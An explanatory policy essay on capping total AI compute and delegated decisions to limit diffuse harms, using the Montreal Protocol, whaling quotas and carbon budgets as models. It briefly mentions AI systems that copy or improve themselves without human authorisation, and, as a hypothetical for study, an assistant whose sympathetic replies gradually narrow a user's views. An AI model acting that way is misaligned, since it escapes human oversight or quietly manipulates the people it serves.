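# Aggregate caps on AI compute and delegated decisions as limits on diffuse risk

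## What an aggregate cap is and why it is proposed for AI

An aggregate cap limits the total amount of an activity across everyone who engages in it. It can apply to the total over a period, such as tonnes per year, or at a given moment, such as the number of machines in existence. Environmental policy has used limits of this kind for decades. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shrank the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, climate scientists calculate carbon budgets, and fisheries regulators set quotas on the total catch. The two main candidates for AI are a cap on the total computing power behind the most advanced, or "frontier", systems and a cap on the share of important decisions that people hand over to AI.

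Limiting a total, and not only individual acts, is meant to prevent diffuse harm, which many small contributions produce together though none of them causes it alone. Suppose a lake can absorb 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day before its fish start to die. Twenty factories stand on the shore, and the law allows each to discharge 10 kilograms a day. Each discharges 9, so the lake receives 180 kilograms a day and the fish die, though nobody has broken the law. Closing any one factory would not save the fish, because the other nineteen would still discharge 171 kilograms. Regulators could bring the total down to 100 by halving the individual limit to 5 kilograms, but the total could exceed 100 again if a twenty-first factory opened. A cap of 100 kilograms on the whole lake would still hold, because the new factory would have to fit under the same total.

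A bright line is a rule whose breach an inspector can establish without weighing circumstances, such as "no more than 10 kilograms" rather than "no unreasonable discharge". The usual term in AI policy is "red line", which also implies that a breach is a severe harm. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists three properties of a good red line: the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable, a violation is a severe harm that society plainly finds unacceptable, and the rule applies consistently across places and times. Diffuse harm lacks the second property. In the lake, the twelfth factory's 9 kilograms push the total past 100, but they are no worse than the first factory's 9 kilograms, and a ban on outrageous single acts would cover neither discharge.

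An aggregate cap can still be a bright line, because either the lake received more than 100 kilograms or it didn't. But a breach doesn't show who caused it, so a working cap also needs a rule for dividing the total.

### Compute, and the kinds of limit on it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on numbers such as 3.7 and 0.02. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's rating in FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. The amounts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

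To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. According to the same article, the compute for all that inference can eventually exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A cap that covered only training could therefore miss most of the total.

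Most existing rules on compute instead use per-run thresholds, which apply to a single training run or model regardless of the total across all of them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that most of them also start from the training compute of individual models. The purpose of these thresholds is to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, not to limit total compute. If forty companies each trained one model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all forty would stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they would have used thirty-six times that amount.

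Caps on a total also differ in whether they limit a flow, such as the FLOP that all data centres perform in a year, or a stock, such as the number of AI chips in those data centres at any one time. Limiting the stock also limits the flow. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could perform about 3 × 10²² in a year of non-stop work, so a million of them could not exceed roughly 3 × 10²⁸. But a cap on annual FLOP alone would not limit the stock, so companies could keep accumulating idle chips and, if they decided to use them, exceed the annual limit within weeks.

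A cap can be absolute, fixing an amount, or it can be a share cap, fixing a fraction. For example, a rule might let a company spend at most half of its compute on capabilities R&D, meaning research and training intended to make AI systems more capable, as distinct from serving customers or safety research. A company with 10²⁸ FLOP a year could put 5 × 10²⁷ into such work. If its compute quadrupled the next year, so would the permitted amount, and its research could grow fourfold without breaking the rule. Anyone worried about the pace of research would therefore want an absolute cap. A share cap is more relevant to worries about who runs a country's courts or power grids, because human influence depends on the proportion of decisions people still make, not their total number.

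### The diffuse risks of AI

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that AI can do catastrophic damage by accumulation. The paper contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the "decisive" route, a single event causes the catastrophe, typically the arrival of a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goal. On the "accumulative" route, a series of smaller disruptions makes economies and governments less resilient, until a trigger they could once have withstood causes a collapse.

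Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world of 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are full of security holes, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these is an existential threat by itself. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and governments busy with crises at home cannot organise a joint response.

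The paper compares this build-up to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate. The comparison works well as an explanation of why nobody notices in time, but less well as a model for adding up the harms. Tonnes of carbon dioxide can be summed because each has much the same effect whoever emits it, whereas deepfakes, layoffs and hacked refrigerators have no common unit. In Kasirzadeh's account, they also do most of their damage by making one another worse.

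Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe the same difficulty for a single user in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. In their hypothetical example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, yet over many sessions the replies may make other explanations harder to consider. They offer the example as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that assistants do this. They also stress that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, because the same replies could have different effects in another order, and a later reply may undo the harm of an earlier one.

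This is a serious problem for anyone drafting a cap, because the cap probably can't apply to the harm itself. It has to apply to something upstream that regulators can add up, such as compute, on the assumption that less of it will mean less harm. Neither paper proposes such a cap. Li and colleagues want studies that follow users over time. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share warnings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced development. To the objection that such effects are too complex to track, Kasirzadeh reasonably replies that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring. But the paper leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and a cap has to be set at a specific number.

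A more specific worry is that people will gradually lose influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for this in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that they contrasted it with the older picture of a sudden loss of control. In their account, AI takes over more of the work that keeps economies, cultures and states going, and those institutions come to depend less on people. Each shift makes the next one easier because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. This can happen without anyone seizing control, through decisions that may each be sensible, such as a ministry letting software draft its rules or a bank letting software approve its loans.

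*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share an assumption, sometimes unstated, that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, the argument would lose much of its force. The assumption also helps advocates of caps, since a tight limit on compute might interrupt that progress.

Labour displacement is a harm in itself and one way people could lose influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widely used, capable AI could push people out of economically viable jobs and leave them unable to pay for basic needs, without any single system or event being responsible. The paper concludes that much of the remedy would have to come from how societies integrate AI and provide for the people it displaces. That counts against a compute cap as the main answer to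 unemployment, because a limit on chips could at best delay displacement, while measures such as income support help displaced workers directly.

The fit is better for the speed of AI development. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere about AI that does AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). In 17 interviews they found a fear of what they call adaptation lag, in which development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it and regulators and institutions would trail behind. The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations), and 16 interviews included doubts that growth would become explosive. Still, speed is a property of the whole field. A company that halved its own pace would do little to slow the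 rest, and any one training run might be harmless if the next came five years later.

### Red lines and what they leave out

The best-known campaign for international limits on AI takes the bright-line approach. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have backed it. It defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its ten examples include bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

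Each example concerns what a particular system can do or what someone does with it. The Call's opening statement lists mass unemployment among the dangers of AI, but none of the ten examples deals with it, and an employer who replaces a clerk with software would violate none of them. The example on children's safety acknowledges that harms can be cumulative and hard to see at first, but it proposes continuous monitoring after release, with no limit on the total. The campaign endorses no specific list and describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. Its organisers may have judged that limits on slow harms would be harder to win support for.

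The same gap appears in the treaty literature. Scholefield and colleagues set aside risks to the labour market, the environment and global equality because the proposals they review are "not directly applicable to them". Other critics doubt that the examples are lines at all. AI already helps with mass surveillance, and models' ability to copy themselves improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to stop it. Participants in a follow-up meeting in London in December 2025 raised a similar problem, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). They noted that companies already use AI to improve AI, so any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary.

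One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. This applies to aggregate caps too. A rule such as "no more than 10²⁸ FLOP a year" is very concrete, but it is only loosely connected to the goal that people should keep control of their institutions.

### Three tests for a cap

A proposed cap therefore has to pass three tests. The first is coherence, which means that limiting the counted quantity must also limit the harm. A cap fails this test if the harm can keep growing while the total stays under the limit, as it could if developers learned to get the same capabilities from less compute. The second is measurability. Someone other than the companies under the cap must be able to establish the total accurately enough to tell compliance from breach. These two tests can conflict, since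 chips are easy to count but several steps removed from any harm, while the share of decisions that people have handed to AI is close to the harm but very hard to count.

The last test is whether the governments and companies whose participation the cap needs would agree to it, and whether they would stick to it once it worked against their interests. The London participants were not hopeful about binding international limits of any sort. They expected governments to avoid them for fear of falling behind competitors, and thought that procurement rules, sector regulations and model laws were more likely to succeed in the near term.

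## Choosing what to count

Anyone drafting a cap has to choose a unit before a number, and the choice of unit largely determines whether the cap is coherent and measurable. The Montreal Protocol combined different chemicals into one total by giving each a weight, and the early whaling agreements did the same with whale species. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, but the whaling unit did nothing to stop crews from hunting the largest species almost to extinction.

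### The Montreal Protocol's unit

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons in fire extinguishers. When these chemicals escape, air currents carry them to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees the chlorine and bromine atoms that destroy ozone. The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) states the aim of controlling "total global emissions", but the treaty limits production and consumption. Governments can count what leaves a factory or crosses a border far more easily than what leaks from millions of refrigerators.

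"Consumption" has a technical meaning here: production plus imports minus exports. A tonne of coolant counts in the year it enters a country's market, even if it then stays sealed inside a refrigerator for fifteen years. Under the calculation rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* (the Secretariat is the UN office that serves the treaty), a country multiplies its tonnage of each substance by that substance's ozone-depleting potential. This weight compares the ozone that a tonne of the substance destroys with the ozone that a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. The country then adds up the results within each group of similar substances:

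weighted consumption of a group = sum of [weight × (production + imports − exports)] over its substances

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12, imports 20 and exports 30, which leaves 90 tonnes. It also makes 60 tonnes of CFC-113 and exports 10, which leaves 50. CFC-12 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so the country's consumption is 90 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 130 weighted tonnes. If its consumption in the baseline year was 200 weighted tonnes and the limit is 25% of that, it has to come down to 50. That could be 50 tonnes of CFC-12, 62.5 tonnes of CFC-113 or a mixture, and the effect on the ozone layer would be about the same.

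Countries can't make such exchanges between groups. Halon-1301 has a weight of 10, but halons have their own limit, so a country can't give up ten tonnes of CFC-12 to make an extra tonne of halon-1301. Grouping also reduces the effect of errors in the weights, because weights matter only where one substance can replace another under the same limit. In 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the weight of the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. Methyl bromide is alone in its group, and each country's limit is a percentage of its own past level. A country that applies the new weight to both the past and current years may therefore use as many tonnes as before.

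The schedule for developed countries, as later meetings tightened and extended it, runs as follows. Developing countries have later deadlines.

| Substances | Weights | Baseline | Permitted share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1986 | 100% from mid-1989, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| Halons | 3 to 10 | 1986 | 100% from 1992, zero from 1994 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 1991 | 100% from 1995, 75% from 1999, 50% from 2001, 30% from 2003, zero from 2005 |
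| HCFCs, an early replacement for CFCs | 0.02 to 0.11 for the main commercial ones | 1989, plus 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption | 100% from 1996, 65% from 2004, 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, zero from 2020 |

### Exemptions and substitutes

The treaty allows two kinds of exception to its zero limits. Some exempt uses are still counted and have their own ceiling. Until 2030, for example, a developed country may consume HCFCs up to 0.5% of its baseline each year, but only to service old refrigeration and fire equipment, manufacture rocket engines and treat burns. Other uses are not counted and have no ceiling. These include methyl bromide for quarantine treatment of shipped goods, and any substance that a factory uses up entirely as feedstock (raw material for another chemical).

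According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), governments accepted the feedstock exemption because they thought only 0.5% of feedstock escaped and expected its use to decline. The magazine reports a study in *Nature Communications* which found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. For every 100 tonnes used in 2000, the old assumption implied a leak of half a tonne; use has since grown to 263 tonnes, of which about 9.5 tonnes leaks. The study estimates that these emissions could delay the recovery of ozone in the middle latitudes by about seven years. An AI cap that exempted, say, safety research or customer service would run the same risk, because nothing in the cap would limit how much the exempt use grew.

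Substitutes caused a different problem. Companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases but didn't count under the original limits because they don't deplete ozone. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments gave HFCs their own limit with different weights, based on how much a tonne warms the climate over a century compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675, so replacing HFC-134a with the same amount of HFC-32 cuts a manufacturer's count by more than half. Most developed countries had to cut to 90% of their baseline in 2019 and to 60% in 2024, and must reach 15% by 2036. The amendment had 164 parties by September 2025. The 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), estimated that the amendment would avoid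 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

The treaty now lists two weights for many chemicals, one for damage to ozone and one for damage to the climate. A tonne of HCFC-22 does 5.5% as much damage to ozone as a tonne of CFC-12, but about 17% as much to the climate. A chemical's weight therefore depends on the harm in question. This is an awkward precedent for a cap on compute, which people propose as a remedy for several harms at once.

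### Results

Ozone-depleting chemicals have declined more visibly than the damage they cause. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. Ozone was projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies stayed in place. Those dates, which WMO reported in 2025, come from the 2022 edition of a scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. The executive summary of the next edition, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has since appeared, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

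Harm measured in a single year can be misleading. The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to weather, particularly an unusually powerful ring of cold winds around Antarctica. NOAA and NASA scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, and a NASA researcher estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. Governments could check each year whether countries had kept to their limits on these chemicals, but confirming that they had counted the right thing took decades of measuring the harm. An AI regulator would probably face at least as much noise. Unemployment, for example, rises and falls with interest rates as well as with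 any effect of AI.

### The blue whale unit

In 1944 the whaling nations decided to set an overall limit on the Antarctic catch. Ray Gambell (1993) describes how they chose the unit in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*. They wanted a simple system that would not favour any company or country, and the industry already had a formula from its 1930s agreements to restrict oil production. Under it, one "blue whale unit" equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The first limit, for the 1946/47 season, was 16,000 units, about two-thirds of the average catch before the war. Crews could fill it with 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fin whales, 96,000 sei whales or any equivalent mixture.

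The weights were based on oil yield, not on how many animals of each species were left or how fast they bred. A crew that sighted a blue whale and a fin whale had good reason to chase the blue, which yielded twice the oil for probably similar effort. When blue whales became scarce, the fleet could fill the same quota with fin whales and then with sei whales, and the total in blue whale units would not show the change.

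The International Whaling Commission, which took over the regulation of whaling under a 1946 convention, protected blue whales in most Antarctic waters in 1963 and throughout the Southern Hemisphere in 1967. It replaced the unit with separate limits for each species in 1972. By then, whaling had severely depleted blue whales. In 1989 the Commission's scientists estimated that there were 453 blue whales, and possibly as few as 200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survival Questioned*, compared with some 250,000 in Antarctic waters before commercial whaling.

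The unit was only one cause. In Gambell's account, the whaling countries insisted on a total that was far too high, and because the Commission could not divide it among them, their fleets raced for the largest share in what people called the "Whaling Olympics". A lower total would have spared some whales of every species, but only a very small total in blue whale units could have protected the blue whale in particular, because crews could fill all of it with blue whales.

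### Conditions for a good unit

The contrast suggests four conditions. First, contributions must be interchangeable, so that a cut in one place makes up for an increase in another. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage wherever it leaks, but sparing two fin whales does not make up for killing a blue whale. Second, the harm must depend on the total. Ozone loss depends on the total chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, but the survival of blue whales depended on how many of them were caught, not on the total catch across all species.

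Thirdly, the weights must be known, and they must measure harm. The treaty's ozone weights are estimates that governments can revise. Where scientists know an HCFC's effect only as a range, countries must use the highest value, so an error is more likely to overstate the damage than to understate it. Finally, the thing being capped must pass through points where someone can count it. Whales did, because crews processed them on factory ships, and the whaling agreement of 1937 had already required a government inspector on each ship. The blue whale unit was easy to count but still failed, because it didn't measure harm.

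### Testing total compute

Compute is the easiest thing to count. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that large-scale AI work is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power. A few companies dominate key steps in making those chips, much as a limited number of chemical plants made CFCs. Joel Christoph's World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) adds that cloud companies already record each chip's usage by the hour for billing.

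The weights are less satisfactory. Engineers can convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same total performance. This conversion weights each kind of chip by the useful work it can do, which is closer to counting whales by their oil than to the ozone formula's weighting by harm. The same chip can do that work for a cancer laboratory or a propaganda office.

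The same amount of compute can also produce more or less capable models, depending on how developers divide it among training runs. Sastry and colleagues note that models' general performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. One training run of 10²⁷ FLOP adds as much to the total as ten runs of 10²⁶, but it will usually produce a more capable model than any of the ten. A cap on the total would let developers concentrate it in one enormous run, so anyone worried about the most capable models would also need a per-run threshold.

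Some harms depend on total compute more than others, and the closest match is AI's electricity use. Christoph cites an estimate by the International Energy Agency that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030, roughly as much as Japan. A chip draws power whatever its owner uses it for, so this burden depends on the total rather than the purpose. But electricity is already metered, so a government that wanted to limit the burden could cap power use directly and would gain little by counting FLOPs.

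Compute makes the most sense as a unit when the harm is the speed of AI development. Developers need it for experiments, for training and for running AI systems that help with research, and a cut at one company can at least partly offset growth at another. Even then, a cap on total compute would limit that speed only loosely. If a company had 10²⁸ FLOP a year and used 30% for capabilities R&D and the rest for serving customers, it could raise the research share to 60% under a frozen total, doubling its research compute from 3 × 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the Montreal Protocol's approach, compute for capabilities R&D would be a separate group with its own limit.

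Job losses depend more on how compute is used than on the total amount. Replacing workers on a large scale takes a lot of inference, so a low enough cap would limit how much work AI could do. But if compute became scarce, its price would rise, and companies would drop their least valuable uses first, perhaps free chatbots and video filters. Software that does the work of well-paid staff could be among the last uses they dropped, so a cap that halved total compute might reduce job losses by much less than half.

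Compute is an even poorer match for the gradual loss of human influence. Suppose an AI system uses 10¹⁶ FLOP to assess one application for a loan or a welfare benefit, roughly what a large model might need to process several thousand words. A hundred million assessments would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A country could hand over all its lending and welfare decisions to AI without a visible change in its total compute.

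Compute is also a poor measure of the harm from propaganda, deepfakes and long conversations with individual users. A few seconds of fake audio take little compute but can do more damage than a million harmless summaries, depending on who hears them and when. The order of an assistant's replies may matter too, as Li, Jiang and Liu argued, but a compute total doesn't reflect it.

### Separating frontier compute from the rest

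Most proposals would cap only "frontier" compute. Whether a model is at the frontier depends on how it compares with other models, which changes with every release, so drafters need something more stable to count. The obvious candidates are chip type and training run size.

A boundary around chips is the easier one to check. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end chips for data centres, and they recommend that governments exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from control, which would keep phones and laptops out of the count. The Montreal Protocol similarly excludes chemicals already inside a finished product, such as a refrigerator. But the same data-centre chips are also used to forecast the weather and choose which advertisements people see, so a limit on all of them would restrict plenty of work that no one considers dangerous.

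Counting only large training runs comes closer to what people mean by "frontier", but developers could get around it. If only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP counted, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save it, and treat further training as a new run. Three such stages would use 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and add nothing to the official total. Christoph lists this splitting of workloads among the proposal's unsolved design problems. Regulators could require developers to add up every stage in a model's history, but tracing that history is harder than counting chips. Even if the training run is counted, the finished model is easy to copy and people can use it on uncounted chips.

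Exempting harmless purposes, such as medical research, would narrow the first boundary. But inspectors would then have to know what each chip was doing, and the experience with feedstock suggests that exempt uses should be capped too. It is probably more reliable to count all the work done by AI chips in large data centres and set the limit high enough to leave room for harmless uses. The cap would then apply to large-scale AI compute in general, so calling it a "frontier" cap would be misleading.

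### Compute as a proxy

These mismatches do not rule out compute, because the Montreal Protocol also caps a proxy. It limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, although the damage to ozone depends on emissions. Those limits also constrained emissions because almost all of the chemicals produced would eventually escape unless someone destroyed them.

Supporters of a compute cap can argue that the alternatives are worse. People can copy the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms, at almost no cost, and the same is true of trained models. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because it is physical and because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip. Rules for particular uses have to name those uses, but diffuse harms tend to come from combinations that nobody has thought to name. If every large-scale use of AI needs chips, a cap on chips would limit all those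 uses together, including the ones regulators have not foreseen.

This argument is strongest for a very tight cap. If the total were only enough for a tenth of today's AI use, most harms from widespread use would probably shrink, however different uses were weighted. A looser cap gives users more room to rearrange their compute, so it matters more that some FLOPs do more harm than others. But a tight cap would also restrict beneficial uses. Chlorine made CFCs harmful, and manufacturers could find coolants without it. No one can remove the harmful part of compute, because the same arithmetic speeds up medical research and replaces clerks.

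The link between compute and harm is also less stable than the link between CFCs and ozone loss, because better algorithms let developers do more with each FLOP, while a molecule of CFC-12 does the same damage now as in 1987. Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of governing compute, along with specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. They warn that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They discuss slowing the overall pace of AI, but only as an illustration, and say they disagree considerably about which options would be desirable. They advise using compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm has occurred.

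On balance, compute is a reasonable unit for limiting the speed of AI development, provided that research compute has its own limit. It is a crude unit for limiting job losses and would work only if the cap were set low. The loss of human influence and the damage to public debate could keep growing even if a compute cap were fully met.

### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph tries to solve the problem of weights with a permit system. A regulator would first decide which training runs are "high-stakes", using compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability. It would then cap the total compute for such runs over a given period and issue tradable permits in units of compute. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier for each developer, so developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties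 would enforce the system.

A developer needs permits for the compute of its run times its multiplier. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 needs permits for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a developer with a multiplier of 2 needs permits for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times as many. If permits are expensive, the second developer has a strong reason to improve its safeguards, and this incentive is the main attraction of the scheme.

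It also means the cap no longer limits physical compute. With permits for 10²⁸ units, developers could do ten runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at a multiplier of 1, but twenty at a multiplier of 0.5. That would be fine if half the multiplier meant half the risk. The Montreal Protocol allows the same kind of exchange when a country replaces CFC-12 with a larger tonnage of CFC-113, and this works because chemists have established the weights.

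Christoph would get the weights from evaluations, which are a much weaker source than the calculations from laboratory measurements used for the best-established ozone weights. An ozone weight applies to a chemical regardless of who makes it, whereas a risk multiplier would apply to a particular developer, who would save money with every reduction and could press the evaluators for one. A developer also needs its permits before training begins, when there is no finished model to evaluate, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans and earlier models, and perhaps adjust the bill afterwards.

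A more basic problem for diffuse harms is that the evaluations would assess safeguards and the risk of misuse, which are features of a single model. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may put just as many translators out of work as one that doesn't. A multiplier for job losses would need an estimate of the jobs lost per unit of compute, which would depend on who bought the model and how they used it. The scheme also covers only training runs, while many diffuse harms come from use. Christoph counts it as an advantage that trading would direct scarce compute to its "highest-value uses", but whalers also took the most valuable catch first.

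Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular applications. The idea has some promise as a way to make developers pay for weak safeguards. To limit diffuse harm, though, a drafter would do better to borrow the treaty's groups than to wait for reliable multipliers. Training, other research and inference could each have a separate limit, measured against its own past level, which would avoid having to convert between them.

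## Setting the number

Climate scientists have estimated how much warming each tonne of carbon dioxide causes, so they can calculate how much more people can emit before the planet passes a given temperature. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm from a unit of compute or a delegated decision. Whoever sets an AI cap would have to choose the number on other grounds and still get governments and companies to respect it.

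### The carbon budget

The warming that carbon dioxide causes is close to proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses this relationship to work out how much CO₂ the world can still emit. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, apply its method to the latest data. In words, the formula is:

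remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future non-CO₂ warming − delayed warming) ÷ warming per tonne of CO₂ − allowance for feedbacks

Non-CO₂ warming comes from methane and other pollutants. Delayed warming is the warming that past CO₂ would still cause after emissions stopped, and its central estimate is zero. The feedbacks are natural processes, such as thawing permafrost, that add to warming.

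For a limit of 1.5 °C, the paper starts with the 1.24 °C of human-caused warming averaged over 2016–2025 and sets aside 0.10 °C for future non-CO₂ warming, which leaves 0.16 °C for CO₂. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 356 billion tonnes. Because 1.24 °C is a ten-year average, the count starts in the middle of the decade, and people emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those, and 7 billion for feedbacks, leaves 136 billion. The paper's figure is slightly lower, at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, presumably because it uses unrounded inputs.

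At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last a little over three years. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, which would leave about 87 billion at the end of the year.

A budget of 130 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. For better odds the budget has to be smaller, as these estimates by Forster and colleagues show (in billions of tonnes from the start of 2026):

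| Chance of staying below the limit | 10% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 480 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 10 |
| 2.0 °C | 2,300 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 600 |

The spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the warming per tonne. It matters most for 1.5 °C, where the remaining budget is so small that the largest figure in the row is 48 times the smallest. For 2 °C, the largest is less than four times the smallest. The table also assumes large cuts in other pollutants, including a fall of about half in methane between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how those cuts go, the budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the central estimate for 1.5 °C.

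The estimate also changes with the science. The central figure for 1.5 °C has fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since the IPCC calculated it from the start of 2020. Emissions account for about 250 billion of that, and most of the rest comes from a new estimate of how much cooling the world will lose as it cleans up aerosols, fine particles that partly mask warming. Revisions can also offset emissions. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the central estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes over the past year, although the world emitted 42 billion, because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected. For the same starting date, the Global Carbon Project estimated 170 billion.

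Even the best-studied number of this kind, the carbon budget, is uncertain and depends partly on political choices. Scientists can estimate the budget for each temperature limit and each probability of staying within it, but they can't determine whether the world should accept 1.5 °C or 2 °C of warming, or a one-in-three risk of exceeding that limit rather than one in ten.

### Budgets with legal force

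Unlike the scientific carbon budget, a legal carbon budget is binding. In the United Kingdom, the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, defines it as a cap on the country's greenhouse gas emissions over a five-year period. Each budget is an interim target on the way to net zero emissions in 2050. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the Committee recommends a level, the government proposes one and Parliament votes on it. The Committee then reports to Parliament every year on progress, most recently in *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

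These numbers depend on both the global budget and Britain's share of it. Parliament has to choose that share, with advice on what is affordable and technically possible.

The UK met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and is on track for the fourth and fifth, according to Zemo's *Climate Change Committee urges faster electrification in latest progress report* (2026). This good record doesn't prove that the caps reduced emissions, because the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic both did so independently of the Act. Later targets look harder to meet. Carbon Brief reports that the government has no plan for 17% of the cuts the UK needs to meet its 2030 pledge under the Paris Agreement. Parliament nevertheless passed the seventh budget in 2026, which requires a cut of about 87% for 2038 to 2042, according to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon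 Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026).

The British example shows that a number chosen by politicians can have legal force and last through changes of government, which is encouraging for an AI cap. But those politicians started from a measured relationship.

### The missing curve for AI

A compute budget would need the same ingredients. For job losses, the simplest version would be:

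remaining compute = (job losses that society will accept − losses so far) ÷ losses per FLOP

The first term is a political choice, like the choice between 1.5 °C and 2 °C. The second term is already hard to separate from job losses with other causes. Climate scientists have largely solved the equivalent attribution problem. Forster and colleagues attribute 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C of warming observed over 2016–2025 to human activity.

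No estimate of the last term exists. Suppose someone estimated that every 10²⁸ FLOP puts 100,000 people out of work, and that society would accept another million job losses. The budget would then be 10²⁹ FLOP. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the budget could be anything from 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP. The estimate might also be useless a year later, because the jobs lost per FLOP would change whenever companies found new uses for AI or better algorithms.

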